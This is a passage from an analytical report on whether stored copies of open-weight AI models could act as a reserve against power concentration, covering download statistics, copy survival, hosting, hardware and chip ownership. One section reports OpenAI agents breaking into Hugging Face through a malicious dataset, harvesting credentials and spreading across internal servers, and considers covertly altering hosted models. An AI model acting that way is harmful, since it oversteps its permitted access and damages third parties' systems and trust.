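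*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a third, much lower count of 942.1 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face between November 2023 and March 2026. That is less than half of what Hugging Face reported for seven months of 2026. Growth explains part of the difference, since monthly Qwen downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026. But seven months at the February rate would total only about 1,075 million. Scope probably explains much of the rest. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 models that write text, leave out small models that only sort or search it, and removed unexplained spikes from their older data.

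| Who counted | Period | What the count covers | Qwen | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Text-writing models on Hugging Face | 942 million | 476 million (Llama) |
| Hugging Face, summer report | First seven months of 2026 | Models on Hugging Face | 2,045 million | 227 million |
| Alibaba | Six months to August 2026 | Not stated | Over 3 billion | – |

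Counts of derivatives, the models people make by altering a published one, vary just as widely. Hugging Face (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000 in its spring report, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By the autumn report the number had passed 170,000, according to Ifeng. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. These counts depend on labels that uploaders fill in themselves, and some uploaders don't name the parent model.

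Only some derivatives could stand in for a lost parent model. These include fine-tuned models that contain a full set of altered weights, and quantised versions, which contain the full set at lower precision. Many others are adapters, small files that hold only the changes and are useless without the parent. The 170,000 derivatives counted on Hugging Face also share a single host. Its storage software stores identical blocks of data only once, so repeated uploads of the same file may add very little new data.

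Llama was the default choice before Qwen. Lambert and Brand date the change to September 2025, when Qwen's total overtook Llama's at about 325 million. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent in February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69 per cent. Llama's loss of popularity doesn't delete the copies people already have, so it matters less to a reserve than it would to a company selling Llama.

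DeepSeek publishes fewer models than Alibaba, and its best-known ones are very large. Models with more than 70 billion weights made up 55 per cent of DeepSeek's downloads in the first seven months of 2026, against 9 per cent of Meta's, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report. Many people use DeepSeek's models through hosting companies' copies instead of downloading their own. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to these companies, DeepSeek's models received 31.1 per cent of the traffic to leading open models in January 2026, more than any other developer's. A large model can therefore be very popular while only a few hundred organisations hold it.

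### What a download leaves behind

Lambert and Brand define a download as any web request to a model's Hugging Face repository. For most models, the site counts requests for a small settings file that accompanies the weights, so a program that only checks for updates can add to the download count.

Software companies produce many of these download requests. Each time a programmer changes the code, an automatic test may start a temporary machine, fetch a model, run it for a minute and wipe the machine. A test that ran fifty times a day would add about 18,000 downloads a year without leaving a copy. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, kept fetching OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

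*Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) explains that people also download the same model repeatedly, sometimes to push up its download count. It reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. That is more than Lambert and Brand found for all Llama models combined over more than two years, although both used Hugging Face data.

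In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to remove repeat downloads. They used the hub's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Their main results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because they judged that old models attract mostly automatic traffic.

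Counting this way changes the ranking. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent of downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent, and the most downloaded single model was DeepSeek-R1. This period somewhat favours DeepSeek because it includes the excitement over R1 but not Qwen's surge at the end of 2025. Still, a good part of Qwen's lead in the raw counts probably comes from machines repeatedly downloading small models.

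A group called lmstudio-community ranked first, ahead of both companies, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a home computer. Users download a model once and then keep using the stored file, so these downloads are better evidence of lasting private copies than Alibaba's 3 billion downloads.

Even genuine copies may not last, and people don't tell Hugging Face when they delete one. According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Someone short of disk space has good reason to delete a 140-gigabyte file they no longer use.

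Download counts can also understate the number of copies. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers. Cloud providers keep their own copies for customers, and Hugging Face's figures exclude torrents and ModelScope. If one in 10,000 of Qwen's 2,045 million downloads in 2026 left a lasting copy, there would be about 200,000 copies. If one in a million did, there would be about 2,000, spread over the more than 460 models that Alibaba has published. Both fractions are guesses, and the true fraction could lie outside this range.

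### Mostly very small models

Among Hugging Face models whose uploaders declared a size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1 per cent, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. The pattern changed little in 2026, when models above 70 billion weights had 3 per cent of downloads.

Most of these small models could do little to help a resistance movement. The best example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find sentences with similar meanings. It is useful inside an archive or a website, but it cannot answer questions or write code. Of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026, 13 date from 2022, and none came out in 2026.

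The figures are better for models that write text. In Lambert and Brand's narrower sample, models with 7 to 9 billion weights accounted for 33.8 per cent of downloads, and all models under 10 billion accounted for about 75 per cent. An ordinary laptop can run many of these, and they are good enough for many absolute uses.

A small share of downloads can still be a large number. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's, which implies roughly 37 million for Moonshot in seven months. Since 88 per cent of those were for models above 70 billion weights, people or programs requested Moonshot's big models more than 30 million times. The number of lasting copies must be far smaller, because these models take so much storage and computing power, but it is very unlikely to be only a handful.

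Quantisation helps large models spread because the smaller files need less memory. Volunteers have converted even Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights, to GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. Users download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, according to Wallstreetcn.

### Concentration among models and among holders

Most models on the hub are rarely downloaded. In the summer report, 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The number of useful backups is therefore smaller than the three million models on the site.

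*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracks this concentration over time, partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge monopolies. The index is the sum of every participant's squared share. If one developer had all the downloads, it would be 1, and if ten developers had a tenth each, it would be 0.1. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then shrank, while the share of developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 concentration started to rise again by model, developer and country, and DeepSeek and Qwen were among the likely causes. The pattern held when the researchers changed their cut-off for old models from a year to six months.

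The rise in the index does not mean the reserve is weaker, because the index measures whose models people download, while the reserve depends on who holds copies. If every household on Earth kept one copy of the same Qwen model and nothing else, the index would be at its maximum, yet confiscating every copy would be practically impossible. If people instead used a thousand equally popular models, each stored by only three people, the index would be very low, but a few accidents could destroy most of the models. However, when everyone holds the same model, everyone also shares its faults, including any that its developer put there on purpose.

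There are no comparable figures for the holders of these copies. Hugging Face presumably has more data than it publishes, since it has to tell users apart to avoid counting them twice in a day. The published data set identifies nobody, but a government that obtained the company's own records might be able to start listing places to search, which would make the copies somewhat less secure as insurance. Torrents are no more private, because everyone sharing a file can see the others' network addresses.

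### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model and each has a 99 per cent chance of losing it, because the police find it, the disk fails, or the holder gets frightened. If these losses are independent, the probability that every copy disappears is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. On average, ten copies survive. About 460 holders would be enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one copy survives.

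One surviving copy may be enough to start again, but its holder needs a way to pass the file on, and recipients need a way to know that it is genuine. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so anyone who wrote down the hash when the developer released the model can check a copy that turns up years later.

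The weak point in this calculation is the word "independent". Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance of some single event that removes all the copies together. If c is the probability of that event, p is the probability that a holder loses a copy for separate reasons, and n is the number of holders, then

chance that at least one copy survives = (1 − c) × (1 − pⁿ)

With c at 30 per cent and p at 99 per cent, 100 holders give a survival chance of about 44 per cent, and either 1,000 or a million give almost exactly 70 per cent. Beyond about a thousand holders, further copies add almost nothing to that chance unless the shared cause cannot reach them.

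If the 1,000 holders are split into two groups of 500, each facing a separate and unrelated 30 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of both disasters happening is 9 per cent, and the chance that at least one copy survives rises to about 91 per cent. Moving half the copies elsewhere helps more than adding 999,000 in the same place. So the exact number of Qwen copies matters little, and even the pessimistic guess of 2,000 would be enough if most were copies of a few popular models and the holders were sufficiently independent.

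### What could remove many copies at once

The most obvious shared dependence is on Hugging Face. Much AI software downloads models from it by default when a programmer enters a model's name. Even organisations that could run their own download sites rely on it. Ai2 (2026), the American research institute behind the OLMo models, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes).

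If the hub disappeared, people could no longer download replacements for lost copies. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model and that a fifth of the remaining copies disappear each year through deletion and broken disks. About 107 would be left after ten years and 12 after twenty. Popular models would therefore disappear slowly after a hub closed, while obscure ones would disappear quickly, and some of those may exist nowhere else.

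In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company saw no sign of tampering with public models. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking to 9–13 July and names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not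 yet released. Together they carried out more than 17,600 actions.

The public models survived, but this was a mild test, because nothing suggests that the agents were targeting them. An attacker who wanted to damage the reserve could do more harm by subtly altering a model than by deleting it. Deletion is obvious, and people with copies could upload them again. If the attacker replaced a model with an altered version, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have a bad copy and might not notice. The site's hashes would be of limited use if the attacker could change those too. People who had downloaded the model earlier would still have the original, but somebody would have to think of comparing the two versions to detect the change.

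In the same incident, a stored model served as a reserve on a small scale, though no government was involved. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The engineers then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The company now advises others to have a capable model installed and checked before an emergency.

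China's internet filter has blocked Hugging Face, the main hub, since 2023, but the block has not kept open models out of the country. Chinese developers kept working through ModelScope, which Alibaba had opened the year before, through volunteer mirror sites that carry the same files, and through software that bypasses the filter. Chinese companies also kept publishing on Hugging Face for users elsewhere, and within about two years their models had overtaken American ones there.

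But Beijing wants its industry to have good models and was not trying to keep them out. It tolerated ModelScope, a domestic replacement that it could supervise. A government that wanted people to have no models would also have closed ModelScope and gone after the mirrors. The Chinese case shows that blocking a foreign website is a poor way to suppress files when other routes remain open, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government tried to close every route.

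ModelScope's greatest value to the reserve may be for people outside China. Hugging Face has to obey American courts and agencies, and the shutdown of Fable showed how quickly an American order can take effect, whereas ModelScope has to obey the Chinese government. If both sites hold a copy of Qwen or DeepSeek, an order from one government leaves the copy on the other site in place, much like the two groups of 500 in the calculation above. Little-used American and European models have less protection if nobody has uploaded them to ModelScope. No model would be protected this way if both governments wanted it removed, which could happen if someone had used it to design a dangerous virus.

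Cloud hosts are a third shared dependence. Even businesses that have their own copy of Qwen, rather than just renting access to a host's, may keep it on a rented disk in the same few companies' data centres. Hugging Face has also stored its files in Amazon's cloud. An order to three or four American cloud companies could therefore reach Hugging Face's files and a large part of its corporate users' copies on the same day. It would not reach copies on office servers, home computers or Chinese clouds.

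Torrents let people share models without relying on a company to host them. They kept LLaMA available in 2023 when Meta was sending out takedown notices, and the French developer Mistral released its first models that year by posting a BitTorrent link. But people who eagerly share a torrent in the week of a release rarely still share it five years later. Old models are more likely to survive in private archives, which nobody can count.

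The ruler of a mid-sized country would have little control over these dependencies, because the hubs and clouds are all abroad. The US government could close off the largest hub and the largest clouds, which would seriously disrupt the supply of new copies and harm corporate users, but ModelScope and the offline copies would remain. An actor with worldwide reach could seize all the public sites, leaving only the copies people had hidden beforehand.

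A more deliberate backup would be cheap. At half a byte per weight, even Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A few hundred libraries, universities and individuals in different countries, each keeping an offline drive and a record of the hash, would be better protection than another billion downloads by test machines. Nobody has publicly announced such a network, but one could exist, since its organisers would have good reason to keep it private.

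## The hardware needed to run a copy, and who owns it

The third premise of the reserve argument is that the people who hold copies of a model also have enough chips, memory and electricity to run it. A gaming computer can run a small model, but the largest open-weight models need machines that cost as much as a house.

### How much memory a model needs

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer has to read through the model's weights again, which is only quick if they are in fast memory and not on a disk. The memory required is

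memory in bytes = (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each, or two bytes. At that precision, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Quantising the weights to 4 bits each cuts this to 13.5 gigabytes.

Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 126 layers, each of which stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, for a total of about half a megabyte per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, adds about 4 gigabytes. The longest text the model can process, 128,000 tokens, adds about 66 gigabytes. If two people use the model at once, each conversation needs its own memory.

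The table gives the size of four models at 4 bits, before working memory, and the price of a machine that could hold each.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Machine with enough memory | Price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Nvidia DGX Spark, 64 GB | $4,999 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | Apple Mac Studio, 256 GB | About $9,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Apple Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 |
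| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Four 512 GB Mac Studios | About $89,000 |

*Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) gives the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. Qwen 27B fits on cheaper hardware, such as the graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory that Nvidia has sold to gamers since 2020.

The Mac Studio with the fastest chip starts at $5,499, and 256 gigabytes of memory adds $4,000, according to the Apple prices collected in August in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026). A 512-gigabyte version followed in the autumn. The extra memory costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Memory has become scarce because data centres are buying so much of it. The first DGX Spark had 128 gigabytes and cost $3,999 in October 2025;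 a year later, a DGX Spark with half the memory cost $1,000 more. Nvidia's biggest customers will also pay over 15% more for AI servers from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The figure for Kimi K3 is slightly too low, because the 4-bit model files Moonshot published also contain scale factors and some layers at higher precision. They total about 1.56 terabytes. Four Mac Studios have just over 2 terabytes of memory between them, but they would run the model slowly. vLLM's set-up guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends much more expensive equipment, with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight comparable ones from AMD. An online shop offered a desktop computer with a single GB300 for nearly $100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*, and eight at that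 price would cost about $800,000.

### Speed and rounding errors

Having enough memory does not guarantee a useful speed. When one person uses a model, the computer spends most of its time fetching weights, so the limit is roughly

tokens per second = gigabytes the memory can deliver per second ÷ gigabytes of weights read per token

The fastest Mac Studio of 2025 could read 819 gigabytes a second from memory. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, so with the weights stored at 4 bits each, that machine could produce at most four tokens a second.

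DeepSeek-R1 is larger but faster because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which raises the limit on the same machine to 44 tokens a second. All 671 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Kimi K3 similarly uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This design suits private owners fairly well, since they can buy extra memory more easily than a data centre's speed.

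Smaller mixture-of-experts models can run on a machine with too little memory to hold them. Tsai quotes the journalist Federico Viticci as saying that a basic Mac mini with 16 gigabytes of memory would run a Qwen model with 35 billion weights by reading part of the file from the drive. He put the speed at about 17 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

Quantisation makes this possible by rounding the model's weights. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, and the small errors pass through every layer. The llama.cpp project, which makes a popular program for running models at home, tested the smallest LLaMA in 2023. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose by about 2 per cent at 4 bits and by about 15 per cent in the version the project labelled 2-bit. Rounding usually harms bigger models less, though a good average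 can hide larger losses in long calculations or less common languages.

Rounding weights to below about 3 bits takes more care. In January 2025, the small company Unsloth compressed DeepSeek-R1 to 131 gigabytes, or about 1.6 bits per weight. When Unsloth rounded every layer equally, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish. The model worked once Unsloth kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

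### One user or millions

A journalist going through leaked accounts needs one working copy, while a company offering a public service needs many machines and staff to maintain them. The company gets more out of each chip, however, because once a chip has fetched some weights, it can use them to compute many people's next tokens in little extra time. A private owner's chip fetches the same weights for one person, so an expensive machine at home produces much less text than it would in a busy data centre.

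OpenAI's computing power gives a rough idea of how much hardware a large public service needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, of which roughly half served around a billion users. At that ratio of one H100-equivalent to about 1,150 users, a resistance movement or foreign university with 1,000 H100s could serve more than a million people. Most would have to be light users, because an AI agent that works all day needs far more computing power than a person who asks a few questions.

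Cost is already a problem for people who have nothing to hide. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, making it the most frequently named challenge.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions

DeepSeek-R1, published on 20 January 2025, showed how quickly outsiders can get a large model running. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to train other models on its output.

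Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers by 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later. Several smaller hosting companies had offered it sooner. DeepSeek could not keep up with demand, and on 6 February it stopped selling credit for its programming service because it was short of servers. People could still use the same model through these other companies. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order applied to the company's own service, not to a copy of R1 on an Italian's computer.

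Very few Italians had a computer that could run R1. DeepSeek had also published six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated by R1, a method called distillation. These models learned to imitate how R1 works through a problem, at a small fraction of its size. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems, the 32-billion-weight version 72.6 per cent and the 7-billion-weight version 55.5 per cent. Stored at 4 bits per weight, these two smaller versions take up 16 and 3.5 gigabytes. Many people who said in early 2025 that they had R1 running on a laptop were running one of the smaller models, because a popular download program listed them under R1's name.

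The distilled models were much closer to R1 in mathematics than in general knowledge, which takes more weights to store. R1 itself also had limits, though Cloutier, Kan and colleagues exaggerate when they write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They are right to contrast R1 with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which can do many of the programming and office tasks that earn developers of closed models their money.

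Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked computing power, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies had already paid for. One such company, the American open-model host Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

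### Baker, Amodei and a thousand to one

In August 2026, two prominent people in the industry argued publicly about whether open weights spread power if a few companies own most of the hardware. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Dario Amodei had supposedly said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

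Baker then said that if AI is dangerous, the real choice is whether to leave it with a few companies and politicians because distributing it is too dangerous, or to spread it as widely as possible because the greater danger is concentration. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, he added that trusting absolute power to look after people kindly has rarely turned out well.

On 15 August, Amodei replied on X that this was a false choice. He said that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation because of its scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers spend more on them. He thought that open weights help somewhat but are far from sufficient, because they only move some of the power to whoever has the most chips. He preferred rules that constrain the largest developers and leave room for open models. As an analogy, he said that courts protect a vulnerable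 person better than a mob does.

Amodei sells closed models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, much as Nvidia has an interest in the opposite one. His alternative, fair courts and good rules, makes it less likely that anyone will seize power, but the reserve is for people living under someone who has already taken over the courts.

His point about chips is easy to put into numbers. If both sides run the same weights with equally good software, each accelerator, or AI chip, produces about the same amount of work. The ratio of their output is then just the ratio of their hardware:

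entrencher's output ÷ challengers' output = entrencher's accelerators ÷ challengers' accelerators

An entrencher with a million accelerators gets 1,000 times as much work out of the same free model as opponents with a thousand. It can read 1,000 intercepted letters for every one that its opponents write with the model's help.

This advantage matters most for tasks that are just beyond the smaller side's reach. Suppose one side has a thousand accelerators and the other has a million, both are looking for a security flaw, and each accelerator makes one independent attempt per hour. If an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the thousand accelerators are almost certain to find the flaw within an hour, and the million can hardly do better. If the chance is one in a million, the smaller side has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the flaw in that hour, and the larger side has a 63 per cent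 chance.

The entrencher also has more to defend. A government that spreads a million accelerators evenly over 10,000 offices and networks has 100 protecting each one. Challengers who aim all 1,000 of theirs at one office outnumber its defence ten to one until the government notices and moves capacity there, which software could do in minutes. A movement in hiding would also probably have its accelerators scattered over many small sites, where it could use them much less efficiently.

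### Who owns the chips

A ratio like Amodei's is realistic when a powerful government faces domestic opponents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. By then, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so the five companies had about 14 million. A US government that could command all five would have about 14,000 times as many chips as a domestic opposition with 1,000. Its advantage over everyone else in the world combined would be about 2.4 to one. Those others, who include Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and governments, have little in common, so they would not act as one side.

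The ratio would be very different for the ruler of a mid-sized country. If he has 5,000 accelerators, exiles could match him by renting 5,000 from foreign cloud companies. At $3 per chip per hour, this would cost $360,000 a day, which is far too much for most exile groups but not for a friendly government.

The companies that train the best models own relatively little hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Another Epoch AI estimate attributes fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Amodei said open weights would shift power to the leading AI developers, and perhaps to hardware suppliers. On these figures, cloud companies would gain the most power, since they can cut off anyone who rents their chips.

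*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, argues that these two developers earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid other customers. If Patel is right, everyone else would have fewer chips to rent just as open models grew larger.

Other countries are slowly building their own capacity. After the Fable shutdown, the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models. Kahn reports that the government has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, while Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone at about $50 billion. China has many more chips than Britain, but according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

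These estimates count data-centre chips and leave out gaming cards. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has at least a sixth of an H100's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of them would match the combined peak speed of more than 160,000 H100s. They could run small models for a great many people, but they could not easily run one very large model together, because home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a data centre.

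In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined each ingredient of an AI system, including data, labour, programming tools and computing power. They found that people can inspect, reuse and build on open models, but that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies still control most of the other ingredients.

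Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is strong about markets but weaker about reserves, because the barrier they describe is greatest for large public services. *Open for Business*, the 2023 paper from which the *Nature* article grew, says that computing power limits reuse because training and running large models "at scale" is expensive. The passage, which is quoted in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, explains scale as building a model into a product for widespread public use. Somebody checking a ministry's accounts on a Mac does not need to do this, but a movement that wanted to give a whole country an uncensored assistant would, and the objection applies to it in full.

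According to NTIA, Meta expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, when leading universities had only hundreds, a gap close to Amodei's ratio. Universities could use the Llama weights that Meta published that year, but they could not run nearly as many experiments as Meta.

### Small machines and falling costs

Many absolute uses need very little hardware. At 17 tokens a second, the Mac mini in Viticci's example would generate about 1.5 million tokens a day, more words than ten ordinary novels. That is plenty for translating legal notices or summarising a box of documents, and the results would be no worse if a government owned a million accelerators.

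The best model for a modest machine also keeps improving. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. Mozilla's report compares models using an index that combines several tests. The best model for a single server is 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics chip is 23 points below.

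The cost per task has also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold a year two years later.

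Other estimates of the yearly fall in price are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or about threefold a year. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026.

A stored copy gets only part of this saving. Luna is a newer model that does the same work with less computing power, and it is closed. Someone who has kept R1 on a drive since 2025 still has to move the same weights through the same machine for every token. Better software can speed up an existing model. In tests of Kimi K3 on GB300 chips, engineers raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and K3 check the predictions together. Challengers need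 new models to get the larger savings, so they depend on developers continuing to publish them.

Falling costs also help both sides. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and thinks open models threaten them less as a result. If the cost of a task falls tenfold for everyone, the entrencher's advantage stays at 1,000 to one, but the challengers can do ten times as much as before, so they could translate ten newspapers instead of one.

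### Seizing, metering and cutting power

An entrencher that can't find the files can go after the machines. Unlike a file, which anyone can copy, a chip is in one place at a time and can't be made at home. Large data centres are easy to find because they have addresses, staff and grid connections. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a government that controlled TSMC's exports could also stop challengers from replacing worn-out machines.

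A government could usually control the use of a data centre through the cloud company that runs it, without sending soldiers. Cloud companies have to bill their customers, so they know who rents how many chips and for how long. A government can require them to report large customers, refuse particular ones or stop hosting a model. As the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA, no rule obliges the big cloud companies to host open models.

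Control could also be built into the chip. Buterin's proposed emergency pause would require industrial AI chips to receive fresh approval every week. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill for a milder control in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to verify their location so that officials could detect smuggling. With either control, a government would not need to find the person using the chip. Such controls would have little effect on the gaming cards and laptops that people already own.

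Electricity use reveals large installations. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A thousand H100s in one building would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as 1,100 average American homes, and an electricity company would notice. The world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By contrast, Apple representatives told reporters that a cluster of four Mac Studios can run from one ordinary wall outlet, so its power use would look like a heater's to an electricity company.

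China's campaign against Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent, because miners also run large numbers of power-hungry machines. In 2021 the government banned mining, and provinces ordered power companies to cut miners off. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had more than 40 per cent of the world's mining that spring, none in July and about a fifth by September. Many miners had moved abroad with their machines, but others had apparently stayed and hidden their location until they thought it safe, so China's share probably never fell to zero. Miners had a stronger reason to take that risk than a dissident would, because their machines earned money every hour, while a dissident's would only cost money.

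Smugglers also get around controls on the chips themselves. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Those smugglers had rich customers and a government that wanted the chips. A banned opposition party would have neither, unless a foreign state helped it.

The ruler of a mid-sized country could take over its few data centres, inspect electricity bills and search imports, but he could not stop a foreign host from running Kimi K3 for his opponents over an encrypted connection. The US government could cut its domestic opponents off from most rented computing power within days, leaving them with their own machines and whatever foreign services they could still reach. An actor with worldwide reach could shut down the foreign services too, leaving its opponents with only what they could run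 from a wall outlet without attracting attention. In 2026, that means a small model on a personal computer, or a very large one running slowly on $89,000 worth of Macs.

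## How quickly a stored copy falls behind

The fourth premise of the reserve argument is that the copies stay capable enough to matter. It could fail because the entrencher's AI keeps improving while a stored copy stays the same. Discussions of this problem often confuse the lag between closed and open models with the age of a stored copy. The lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability, so it describes the newest open models. The age of a stored copy matters when its owner can't replace it with a newer model, either because developers have stopped publishing them or because the owner can no longer download anything.

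Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open model had appeared, so a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and only a new release could narrow the gap.

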